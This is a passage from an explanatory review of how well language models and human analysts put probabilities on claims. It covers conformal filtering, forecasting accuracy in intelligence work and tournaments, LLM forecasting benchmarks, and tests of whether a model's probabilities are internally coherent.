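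Those correlations measure how well the method identifies unreliable biographies, not unreliable sentences. The method aims only to rank answers, so an answer scored 0.8 doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of being true. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to sentences in the LoVeC comparison, it ranked them as well as the GRPO model did, but its calibration error was 0.215. It was also about 20 times slower than having a trained model write its own scores. Averaging its scores with the DPO model's raised the rank correlation by about 5 points on average, so each set of scores contained some information that the other lacked.

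### Removing claims until the rest is reliable

Conformal filtering deletes doubtful claims instead of marking them. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) start with a set of checked texts in which every claim has a score. For each text, they find the lowest cutoff that leaves only true claims. In the Ravnskog biography, the false Riga sentence is marked 80%, so the cutoff must be higher. This keeps the four sentences marked 90%, but deletes four true sentences along with the two false ones.

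Suppose we have 19 checked biographies and want 80% of new ones to be free of errors after filtering. We sort the 19 cutoffs from lowest to highest and use the 16th. If a new biography comes from the same source as the others, its own cutoff is equally likely to fall in any of 20 places in the order. The 16th cutoff is strict enough for 16 of those 20 places, or 80%. In general, with n checked texts and an allowed error rate of α, we use cutoff number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

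This 80% is the chance that everything left in the text is true, so if ten claims remained and their errors were independent, each would need a 98% chance of being true.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, checking 50 answers by hand for each of three tasks. Before filtering, only about 25% of the biographies were free of errors. Filtering raised this to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. Scores based on five extra drafts worked particularly well. The guarantee holds even for random scores, but the filter would then have to delete nearly everything to meet it, so the scores need to rank claims well for much of the answer to survive.

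The guarantee also has limits:

- It is an average over texts. A filter could meet an 80% target with 95% of biographies of famous people free of errors and only 50% of those of obscure people, if two-thirds of the subjects were famous. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes an extension by other researchers that aims to make the guarantee hold within such groups.
- It assumes that new texts resemble the checked ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that it failed when the questions changed or when distracting material was present.
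- An empty text contains no errors and so counts as a success. At strict targets, Chen and colleagues found that many outputs had little or nothing left in them.
- Deleting sentences can break a text. Without the Riga sentence, "The workshop" refers to nothing. A language model can smooth over the gaps, but *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that it may add false claims while doing so.

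Chen and colleagues also found that small classifiers can supply the scores when a reference text is available. These classifiers check whether the text supports a claim, and they did as well as language models asked for their confidence, or better, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

### Reports written by agents

*Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (April 2026) presents an agent that divides a topic into sections and sends search queries about each to a model trained to search, read and reason. After each step, this model produces a confidence score through a separate trained output. The researchers describe the score as a measure of how well the evidence so far supports the current conclusion, not as the chance that the final answer is true.

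In a published example about the investor Duan Yongping, the score was 3 after the first search. It rose to 8 when the model opened a page with one sentence listing three investment principles, then fell to 5 after another search. The rise to 8 shows why support and truth can differ, because that sentence repeated a headline the model had already seen in the search results.

On a set of difficult search questions, the agent's normalized calibration error was 0.34, compared with 0.36 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.39 for GPT-4o. The agent did slightly better than these two models, but both were badly calibrated. For finished reports, the evidence is a set of case studies in which claims about numbers and scientific facts got higher confidence than claims about philosophy or policy. That pattern is sensible, but it doesn't show whether claims with higher figures were true more often.

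What an agent's confidence figure means depends on what its training counts as correct. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses a proper scoring rule but labels every step of an attempt by whether the whole attempt succeeded. A correct step in a failed attempt therefore counts as a failure. The resulting figure predicts success at the task, so it would be misleading to read it as the chance that a particular statement is true.

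### Other models, and the fact-checker's mistakes

The trained models in the long-text experiments had between 4 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. The methods work on more than one of the small models. Zhang and colleagues got similar results with Gemma-2-9B, and the method in *Think Through Uncertainty* raised the AUROC of Qwen3-4B on FactBench from 0.51 to 0.66. But each model needed its own training, because the figures have to reflect that model's own knowledge. Larger models make fewer errors, so there are fewer false claims to train on.

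A trained model also learns its checker's mistakes. Suppose 90% of claims about minor mapmakers are true, but the checker rejects a fifth of the true ones because it finds no evidence for them. If it accepts no false claims, it accepts 72% of the total. Training with a proper reward will then lead the model to write 72%, and the model will appear perfectly calibrated in a test that uses the same checker. Rescaling has the same problem, since it fits the figures to the same labels.

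For LoVeC, Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels for 312 sentences with the average of two people's. The rank correlation was 0.88, close to the 0.91 between the two people. This supports the ranking results more than the calibration results, because a checker that is consistently too strict can still put sentences in the right order. The GRPO stage used labels from a copy of Llama, and the scores still came to match GPT-4o's labels more closely, so the improvement at that stage didn't come only from learning GPT-4o's labeling tendencies. The two checkers could still share errors, and ruling those out would require testing the calibration itself against human labels.

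## What does forecasting show about putting precise probabilities on many claims?

It is usually clear whether a forecasted event happened, whereas a fact-checker can mislabel a claim about the past. Forecasting also has a longer record than the practice of having language models state their confidence. Government analysts have graded the statements in their reports for decades, and researchers have compared hundreds of thousands of numerical forecasts with what happened.

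### Scales for expert reports

The classic case for fixed scales comes from Sherman Kent, who headed the CIA's Office of National Estimates. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he describes an officer who reports from aerial photographs that there is a new airfield, that it is "almost certainly" military, and that the country could lengthen the runways and "it is possible" that it will. The photographs show the airfield, but its purpose is an inference and the plans for its runways are a guess about the future. Kent wanted analysts to give such words fixed odds, so that "probable" would mean 75%, give or take 12 points. According to a later CIA note on the essay, this effort did not prevail.

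Describing probabilities in vague words can do harm. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) retell a story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* from before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy took that to mean the odds were good.

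US intelligence analysts now have an official probability scale in *ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has a similar one.

| Kind of term | Kent | ODNI directive | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost or virtually certain | 87–99% | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | – | 80–95% | 90–100% |
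| Likely or probable | 63–87% | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| About even | 40–60% | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | – | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance | 2–12% | 1–5% | 0–1% |

Kent would call the 80% probability on Ravnskog's Riga workshop "probable", and the IPCC would call it "likely". In the US directive, it falls on the border between two terms.

Both current scales separate likelihood from confidence in the evidence. We can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but 50% on a claim about which languages an obscure mapmaker spoke may just mean that the writer has no idea. The percentage alone doesn't show the difference. The IPCC rates confidence from "very low" to "very high" by how strong and consistent the evidence is. The US directive left the levels undefined, and according to the National Intelligence University,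 agencies have used them inconsistently. Analysts also mix up likelihood and confidence. Friedman and colleagues point out that the key judgments of the 2017 US report on Russian election interference used "high confidence" and "moderate confidence" but none of the report's own probability terms.

Research funders have a looser practice called reasoning transparency. In a 2017 guide, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asks writers to say how confident they are in their main conclusions and what kind of evidence supports them. Writers may use percentages or words, with no fixed scale.

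It's hard to score any of these systems. Many IPCC statements are about the causes of past warming or the climate in 2100. Open Philanthropy scored several hundred of its staff's predictions about grants and reported in 2022 that they were fairly well calibrated, but those were dated predictions, not conclusions of research reports. To score US intelligence reports, researchers have asked readers what probability a report implies for an event. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* found that the readers' answers were strongly correlated with their own forecasts, so the method may partly measure what the readers think.

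### Canadian reports with numbers in them

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) studied 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011. The analysts marked each forecast in their internal drafts with one of nine probabilities from 0/10 to 10/10, though the numbers didn't appear in the finished reports. For example, they rated it "very unlikely [1/10]" that either of two countries would start a war within six months.

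Two outside experts later recorded the outcomes. On 1,514 forecasts, the Brier score was 0.074 and the AUROC was 0.94. Giving every event the same probability would have produced a Brier score of 0.240. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they considered likely happened more often than they had predicted, and events they considered unlikely happened less often.

These results look far better than those for claims in AI text, partly because the two studies score different kinds of claims. The Canadian forecasts include events that the analysts expected not to happen, whereas a model-written biography contains mostly statements that the model would rate as likely true. To compare them, we can turn "war, 10%" into "no war, 90%", and do the same for every other forecast below 50%. About 94% of the resulting claims were right. This reversal doesn't change a forecast's squared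 error, so the Brier score is still 0.074, but marking every claim 94% would have given a better score of about 0.06.

The analysts were very good at judging which way events would go, but their numbers gave no further help to a reader who already knew their success rate. Correcting the numbers removes most of the underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes's best correction amounts to temperature scaling with T = 0.45, which turns 75% into 92%. They also tried a simpler version limited to the unit's own nine values, so that 7.5 became 9 and 9 became 10. That lowers the Brier score to about 0.06, the same as the constant's. They chose and tested the correction on the same forecasts, and they warn other agencies not to copy it without studying their own forecasting records.

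A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, tested whether the analysts had done well because they picked easy things to predict. It used 2,013 forecasts containing words such as "likely", which the researchers converted to numbers. Calibration and discrimination were again very good, and the forecasts were again underconfident. The researchers found no support for easy topics as the explanation.

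The Canadian study also shows that much of a report can't be scored this way. The main analysis included only 39% of the reports' 3,881 judgments. A quarter of the judgments were explanations rather than forecasts, such as why a government had acted as it did. Another 15% were conditional ("if X happens, then Y is likely"). Although the analysts tried to be specific, a fifth of the forecasts with numbers were too vague for the experts to say clearly whether they had come true. Counting those as partly right or unknown raised the Brier score from 0.074 to 0.090.

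### When 75% says more than 70%

Many practitioners think fine distinctions between probabilities are an illusion. A former analyst argues in The Cipher Brief that no human or language model can forecast human behavior to within five percentage points, and that a general range is more honest.

Friedman and colleagues tested the value of precise probabilities on 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The 1,832 participants gave percentages for 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers divided the probability scale into bands, rounded each forecast to the middle of its band, and measured how much worse the Brier score became. A scale with three bands corresponds to low, moderate and high confidence, and a scale with two corresponds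 to phrases like "we judge", which tell the reader only that something is probably true.

| Median rise in Brier score after rounding | Seven official US bands | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.9% | 1.2% | 7% | 22% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.6% | 0.2% | 4% | 10% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.9% | 2.4% | 11% | 30% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 10% | 55% | 142% |

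Superforecasters were the top 2% of participants each year. Their losses from rounding look enormous partly because their scores were already so good. When an event forecast at 99% happens, the squared error is 0.0001. With three equal probability bands, rounding that forecast to the middle of the top band, 83%, raises the error to 0.028.

Friedman and colleagues conclude that forecasts are more accurate when probabilities are precise, and the evidence is strong when the alternative is only two or three bands. But using the official seven-band scale reduced accuracy by less than 1% for most forecasters, so seven well-defined words are almost as good as a percentage for an ordinary forecaster.

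The researchers also estimated how few equal bands they could round each person's forecasts into before the forecasts became detectably worse. For superforecasters, the average was 11.3 bands, each about nine percentage points wide. Five-point distinctions, such as 70% versus 75%, would require about 20 bands across the whole scale. The estimate is deliberately conservative, though, so some superforecasters' five-point distinctions may still have been meaningful.

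Such differences are hard to detect because they change the Brier score very little. If a claim has a true chance p and the reader sees q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (p − q)². Suppose a forecaster can tell claims with a 70% chance from claims with a 75% chance, but marks them all 72.5%. This worsens the score by 0.025², or about 0.0006 per claim, which is 0.3% of a score of about 0.20. Merging 94% and 99% into 96.5% also worsens the score by 0.0006, but the score is only 0.033, so the relative loss is about six times as large. The reader also loses more, because claims with a 94% chance are wrong six times as often as claims with a 99% chance.

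The difference between 70% and 75% carries information if claims marked 75% turn out to be true more often than claims marked 70%. An 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 1,250 independent claims at each figure, which is more than any single report contains. Telling 94% from 99% with the same reliability requires about 210 at each. The difference between 70% and 75% matters to a reader mainly when a decision depends on it, for instance if a claim is worth checking only when its chance of error is above 27%.

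Round numbers are also weaker evidence of guessing than they seem. Most of the figures from language models are multiples of five, but so were about three-quarters of the tournament's forecasts, and those forecasts were still informative.

### What made people calibrated

The tournament gave its forecasters unusually good conditions. Other people wrote the questions, which were precise enough for a judge to record the outcome. Forecasters could update their answers, and all of them received scores. The average forecast came 76 days before its question closed.

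*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) analyzed more than 150,000 forecasts from the first two years and found that forecasters were more accurate if they were open-minded, knew more about politics, were trained in probability or worked in teams. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) found that forecasters' confidence roughly matched their accuracy. They were overconfident by about 3 percentage points overall, and by about 1 point when they had training and worked in teams.

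In the analysis by Friedman and colleagues, an untrained forecaster of average skill working alone was precise enough to justify dividing the probability scale into about three bands. An hour of training added roughly 0.7 of a band, and working in a team added roughly 0.4. The project assigned both at random, so they probably caused the gains. Education, numeracy and thinking style made no detectable difference once the researchers had accounted for overall accuracy.

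Regular scoring may not be essential. The Canadian analysts got no systematic feedback on their forecasts, but they had to defend each one to a manager and often to other experts. Mandel and Barnes suspect this made them cautious, which would explain why they were underconfident. With feedback, they could have learned that they were better forecasters than they thought.

A claim in an AI text usually has few of these advantages. "The workshop charted the eastern Baltic for fishing fleets (80%)" has no dates or standard for how much charting would count, so two fair judges could disagree about whether it was true. The model also generated the claim itself, whereas a tournament forecaster has to answer the question as written. In ordinary use, nobody later tells the model whether the claim was true.

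Claims about the past have one advantage over forecasts because the answer already exists. Friedman and colleagues expect people to make finer distinctions about the present and past than about the future, though they had no data to test this.

### Language models against crowds and experts in 2026

Models are now close to the best human forecasters on well-posed questions. The ForecastBench benchmark compares the two using Brier scores adjusted for question difficulty, where lower is better. In October 2025, the best model scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The gap had narrowed to 0.017 by January 2026, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. In July, the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with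 superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, ranked above superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate from different questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the models are being compared with two-year-old human forecasts. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the comparison, but the institute lists the same weakness among its own caveats.

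Another problem is that models can often see a good forecast before they make their own. The pseudonymous Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that 442 of 527 ForecastBench entries scored significantly worse than the market price on the day their forecasts were due. This test is slightly unfair, because the price they saw was ten days older. Without a price, the benchmark's own models scored 51.5 on an index where always saying 50% earns 50. With the price they scored 68.1, and copying it would have earned 70.9. On the 57 resolved market questions that the superforecasters answered, they had a Brier score of 0.083 against the market's 0.100 (lower is better). Most entries therefore did no better than the price they were shown, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters probably did.

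Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs live contests in which AI systems can't see the professionals' forecasts. In mid-2025, a team of the ten best systems trailed a team of ten professionals by 20 points per question on the site's scoring rule. In spring 2026, the gap was 1.25 points on 99 questions. By the summer it was 0.26 points (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026), a gap far too small to show that the professionals were ahead. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual system.

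Markets and other outside forecasts remain hard for language models to beat. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) used 4,974 questions, on which the best single model had a Brier score of 0.095 and a recalibrated outside forecast had 0.076. Combining the two improved the score to 0.073, so the models added a little information that the outside forecast lacked. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four leading models forecast all 104 matches. They made similar predictions and none beat the betting market, but their calibration differed sharply.

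The evidence on calibration is less settled than the evidence on accuracy. Cassi told Bastani and colleagues that current models are broadly well calibrated without correction. But in *Do Your Own Research* (2026), training on about 2,100 questions cut a small model's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128, which was lower than that of any leading model tested. An error of 13 percentage points would be large for a reader who takes each figure literally. Rescaling can help. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own studies, reports that Platt scaling improved AI systems' Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

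### Predictions made in passing

No published study seems to have tested whether this skill carries over to predictions a model makes in passing while writing a report. There are reasons to expect the skill to be at least somewhat weaker there.

A forecasting system does much more work for each probability than a model that just writes "(80%)" after a sentence. The standard Metaculus prompt gives the model the question, its background, the exact criteria for a yes or no, a summary of recent news and the date. Before giving a probability, the model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how each outcome could come about. Many systems also average several attempts, and the prize-winning ones in autumn 2025 used about 28 model calls per question. A model that adds probabilities to its own text may do none of this, although it could do some if it reasons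 at length before writing.

The closest evidence comes from conditional questions, which are a smaller change in the task. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked models questions such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The models did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they partly misunderstood the conditional format. Newer models may do better, and the institute is preparing another test. Conditional statements are common in reports and made up 15% of the judgments in the Canadian sample.

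Good average calibration can also hide large errors on one subject. Alexander notes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year. Errors like these may barely affect a forecaster's overall score in a tournament that covers many subjects, but a report about AI progress would contain dozens of predictions that all miss in the same direction.

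The Canadian analysts' record is the best evidence that forecasts inside a report can be accurate, since the analysts chose their own predictions and made them while writing about a broader subject. But they were specialists, and their managers reviewed each forecast.

A direct test for models would be easy to set up. Researchers could ask a model for a hundred reports with dated predictions and probabilities, rewrite each prediction as a precise question, and ask the same model for a probability in a new conversation on the same day, with access to the same sources. Once the dates had passed, they could score both sets of probabilities against the same outcomes. They would also have to report how many predictions were too vague to rewrite.

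## Do the probabilities within one text agree with each other?

Readers can check whether a text's probabilities agree with each other, unlike whether they are accurate, using only the text and the rules of probability. When researchers ask a model about related claims in separate conversations, its probabilities often break these rules, though some recent models break them only slightly. Researchers have very little evidence on probabilities that a model gives within one long text.

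### Four rules

Four rules cover most of what can go wrong in a text like the Ravnskog biography:

- A claim and its negation add up to 100%. If there is a 90% chance that Ravnskog grew up in Bergen, there is a 10% chance that she didn't. It follows that Bergen, Oslo and Trondheim can't add up to more than 100%, if she grew up in only one place.
- A specific claim is never likelier than a general claim that follows from it. "She died in Tallinn in 1951" can't have a higher figure than "She died in Tallinn".
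- A sentence that joins several claims is never likelier than the least likely of them.
- A claim keeps its figure when the text repeats it in other words, unless new evidence has come up in between.

A biography rarely states both a claim and its opposite, so the first rule mostly matters when a researcher asks extra questions afterwards. The other three apply to ordinary texts. For example, a report breaks the fourth rule if it gives a finding a probability of 70% in the body and 85% in the summary.

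### From three facts to ten sentences

Suppose a sentence makes three claims, with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 95%. If the claims are independent, the sentence has a 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 68.4% chance of being true. The chance is lowest, at 65%, if no two errors ever occur together, because the error probabilities of 10%, 20% and 5% then add up to 35%. It is highest, at 80%, if the two less likely errors occur only when the 80% claim is also wrong. A probability for the whole sentence below 65% or above 80% is therefore inconsistent with the other three.

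If ten sentences are each marked 90%, the expected number of errors is the sum of the ten chances of error, which is 1. This is true no matter how the errors are related, but the chance that all ten sentences are true depends heavily on how they are related.

| How errors occur | Expected errors | Chance that all ten are true |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one sentence is always wrong | 1 | 0% |
| Independently | 1 | 35% |
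| Partly from a shared cause | 1 | 54% |
| All ten sentences are wrong, or none is | 1 | 90% |

The third row is based on an assumed 10% chance that the model has mixed Ravnskog up with another mapmaker. Each sentence has a 45% chance of being true if it has and a 95% chance if it hasn't, which makes 90% overall (0.1 × 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.95).

A shared cause also means that finding one error should lower a reader's trust in the other sentences. In this example, finding one false sentence raises the chance of a mix-up from 10% to 55%, which lowers the chance that any other sentence is true from 90% to about 68%. The ten percentages don't show this, because they would be the same if the errors were independent.

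Errors in real texts seem to cluster. In the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues checked, only 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. If errors were independent, about 89% would have done so, given the biographies' accuracy and average sentence length. Short sentences have less room for a mixture, but that probably explains only part of the gap.

### Does a later figure assume that the earlier sentences are true?

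"The workshop charted the eastern Baltic for fishing fleets (80%)" only makes sense if there was a workshop. The 80% could account for the risk that there wasn't one, or it could assume that there was. Under the second reading, if there is a 90% chance that the workshop existed, the sentence is only 72% likely to be true.

Prompts tend not to specify whether a model should take the earlier sentences as true when it assigns a probability to a later one. The instructions that Zhang and colleagues gave their models, for example, didn't mention it. Meyer and colleagues avoided much of the problem by asking for atomic claims that someone could check independently.

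If each figure assumes that all the earlier sentences are true, multiplying the figures gives the exact chance that the whole text is true, even if the sentences aren't independent. Ten sentences at 90% then have a 35% chance of all being right. The expected number of errors would be 1 if the figures made no assumption about the other sentences. With the assumption, that number can't be calculated from the figures alone, because they don't include the chance that a later sentence is true when an earlier one is false.

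This reading would also make the figures on the biography's two medal sentences coherent. But the second sentence would then be only 72% likely to be true (0.8 × 0.9), and a reader who sees "(90%)" after it can't tell that. A coherence test therefore has to specify which reading the model should use.

### Confident in every sentence, and expecting an error

In 1965 the philosopher David Makinson described the preface paradox, in which an author has good reason to believe every statement in a book but writes in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes. Both beliefs seem reasonable, yet the statements and the preface can't all be true.

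Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, from 1961, is similar. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, so it seems reasonable to believe that any given ticket will lose. Together, those beliefs imply that no ticket will win, which is certainly false.

Probabilities can describe both cases without contradiction. If a book contains 1,000 statements at 99% each, the expected number of errors is ten, and if errors are independent, the chance of no errors is about 0.004%. The author can coherently give 99% to every statement and more than 99.99% to the preface's claim that the book contains an error. A lottery with ten tickets corresponds to the first row of the table above, where each sentence is 90% likely to be true and one is always false.

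The contradiction appears only when someone treats a high probability as plain belief and then assumes that believing each claim means believing all of them together. Kyburg rejected the second step. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) report in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* that this mistake is known in the literature as "conjunctivitis". But rejecting the step conflicts with ordinary reasoning, since people constantly draw conclusions by combining things they believe. The alternative is to deny that a high probability is enough for belief, but then it is hard to say what would be enough for an ordinary factual claim.

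A reader of a tagged text can avoid the choice by keeping the probabilities. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) builds on a classical result that the uncertainty of a conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. If a conclusion follows from five premises that are each 98% likely to be true, it is at least 90% likely to be true. With fifty such premises, the uncertainties add up to 100%, so the result no longer guarantees any minimum probability above zero.

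Language models are not reliable at reasoning about probabilities expressed in words. Hasan and colleagues asked 29 models 14,320 yes-or-no questions, including whether "probably A" and "probably B" together imply "probably A and B". (They don't, since two claims that are each 60% likely may both be true as little as 20% of the time.) They scored each model by the lower of two accuracies, one on questions where the right answer was yes and one on questions where it was no. Only 9 models beat chance, because most leaned towards one answer regardless of the logic.

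### The sure-loss argument

The classic argument for coherence treats probabilities as prices. Suppose someone will buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if a claim is true, at a price equal to the claim's probability. With the biography's figures, a trader can buy a bet that Ravnskog won the medal for 80 cents and sell a bet that she was the first woman to win it for 90 cents, which leaves the trader 10 cents ahead. If she was the first woman to win, the two payments cancel out. If she won but wasn't the first, the trader collects a dollar. If she never won, neither bet pays, so the trader makes at least 10 cents in every case.

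A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a profit. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

One could object that nobody bets on biographies, so the loss is imaginary. But there is a version of the argument without money. For any incoherent set of figures, some coherent set has a better Brier score whatever the facts turn out to be. Replacing the 80% and 90% on the medal sentences with 85% on both is enough to show this:

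| What happened | Total squared error with 80% and 90% | With 85% on both |
|---|---|---|
| She was the first woman to win | 0.050 | 0.045 |
| She won, but wasn't the first woman | 0.850 | 0.745 |
| She didn't win | 1.450 | 1.445 |

The improvement is certain but may be tiny, as in the first and third rows. The calculation also doesn't show which of the two figures was further off.

### Early tests on language models

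Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, half about English weather in 2025 and half about politics. For each pair, they asked separately for the probability of each event, of both, of at least one, and so on. They added and subtracted the answers in combinations that must equal zero if the probabilities are coherent.

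The results deviated from zero much as people's do. Combinations with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms were close to zero, while those with more added terms were too high. A pull towards the middle of the scale would produce this pattern. If a model moves every estimate a fifth of the way towards 50%, the probabilities of a claim and its negation still add up to 100%, but those of three alternatives, exactly one of which is true, add up to 110%. Larger models deviated less, but none was perfectly coherent.

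In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models' forecasts followed ten consistency rules, using questions from forecasting sites and news articles. They counted a violation when the probabilities were at least as inconsistent, by their measure, as giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%. On the questions from forecasting sites, OpenAI's o1-mini broke the negation rule in 58% of cases and the rewording rule in 56%. It had fewer violations on claims that imply another claim (27%) and on conjunctions (24%), where the rules set only limits, not an exact value.

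More coherent models also tended to be more accurate. On the forecasting-site questions, models that violated the rule for conditional probabilities more had worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92. But on the news questions, the correlation for the negation rule was −0.36, so models that broke this rule more were, if anything, slightly more accurate. How well coherence can substitute for checking the facts therefore depends on which rule a researcher picks.

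### Tests on newer models

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6. They gave each model 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and asked 14 questions, each in a separate session, about the probability that the next day's return would fall in one of four ranges or a combination of them. In one particularly incoherent case, a model gave 40% and 38.3% to two neighboring ranges but 81.7% to the two together, instead of their sum, 78.3%.

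For each set of answers, the researchers calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee per dollar staked. This profit equals the smallest adjustment that would make the probabilities coherent, measured by the probability that has to change most. The adjustment averaged 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, which is too little for a reader to notice, and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores were all between 0.197 and 0.216, so they differed far more in coherence than in accuracy. The models ranked similarly on both measures, with a correlation of 0.91.

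Irrelevant remarks from the person asking, such as that they'd had coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%, made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. Most of the remarks tested increased incoherence significantly, and the worst raised it about tenfold. Randomness can't be the main cause of the model's incoherence, because 95% of its answers were the same in all five runs. Similar effects could matter in a long text, where other material, including other percentages, surrounds each claim.

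*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tests negation most directly. It uses 160 short texts, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. For each label, it asks whether that label is the right one and, separately, whether it is not. It compares Qwen3.8-27B with Jev, a closed model from TypeSafe that returns a probability for each question instead of text.

| Source of the figure | Average distance of the sum from 100% | Pairs with both answers above 50% or both below |
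|---|---|---|
| Jev | 6.4 points | 32 of 480 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated | 12.2 points | 57 of 480 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, token probabilities | 29.3 points | 200 of 480 |

Qwen's stated figures were off by more than 10 points less often than Jev's (12% of pairs against 19%), but their errors were larger. Qwen stated 5% or 95% about 70% of the time. Two such figures add up to 100% if the model gives one to a statement and the other to its negation, but to 10% or 190% if it contradicts itself by giving both the same figure. Incoherence also depends partly on how researchers obtain the figure. In the two Qwen rows, the same model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 pairs with one method and in only 10 with the other.

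Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 114% on average. People also tend to give three or more alternatives a total above 100%. A pull towards 50% would only partly explain this. It would raise the probability of each single label and lower that of its complement by the same amount. Li and colleagues found this pattern when they phrased the complement as "either B or C", but not as "not A".

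### When round numbers hide the problem

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tested conjunction and implication with two-step questions. An example would be "Where was the founder of the Baltic Geographical Society born?", which requires naming the founder and then saying where that person was born. They asked Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking the whole question, and then the second step alone with the correct answer to the first step supplied. They reasoned that the model should be at least as confident about the second step alone, since the whole question requires getting both steps right.

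The model was less confident about the second step on 31% of questions when confidence was measured by sampling agreement, but on only 4.9% when the model stated its confidence. However, nearly all the stated figures were close to 100%, and 100% times 100% is 100%, so they could hardly break the rule. They failed a different check. When the model had given several different answers to the same question, its stated confidences in those answers should have added up to 100%, but the totals were off by 506 points on average and were often several hundred percent.

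The 31% is probably too high. Sampling agreement was estimated from 16 answers to each question, so some of the differences are due to chance. The test can also count a reasonable drop in probability as a violation. For example, a model may give a high probability to the founder being born in Lübeck because it has identified the wrong man. If the prompt then names the correct founder, about whom the model has little information, that probability should fall. The model was wrong about the founder, but its probabilities may still have been coherent.

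### The human conjunction fallacy

People often break the conjunction rule in a problem devised by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants read a description of a woman called Linda that suggests an interest in social causes, then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many choose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The second option fits the description better, and people seem to judge that fit instead of the probability.

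It is easy to make the same mistake with the Riga sentence. "In 1912 she opened a map workshop in Riga with her brother Nils" sounds better informed than "She opened a map workshop", but it contains four more details that could be wrong.

In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) found that GPT-5's numerical judgments were more coherent than those of people without training. They tested conjunctions, disjunctions ("A or B") and negation. According to Hasan and colleagues, the study used a single prompt format, so the result doesn't show whether the model stays coherent when the wording changes.

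The Linda problem is famous enough for models to have learned the answer, and changing its wording can make them get it wrong. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave Jev two versions of a choice between an occupation alone and the same occupation plus membership of an activist group. Jev was right in all 500 runs of the original and wrong in all 500 runs of an edited version, where it gave the correct answer an average probability below 3%. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), OpenAI's o1 explained the rule correctly when given an altered version, but answered the original problem instead. So a model that passes a textbook test of coherence may still break the same rule in a biography.

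### Coherent figures can be wrong

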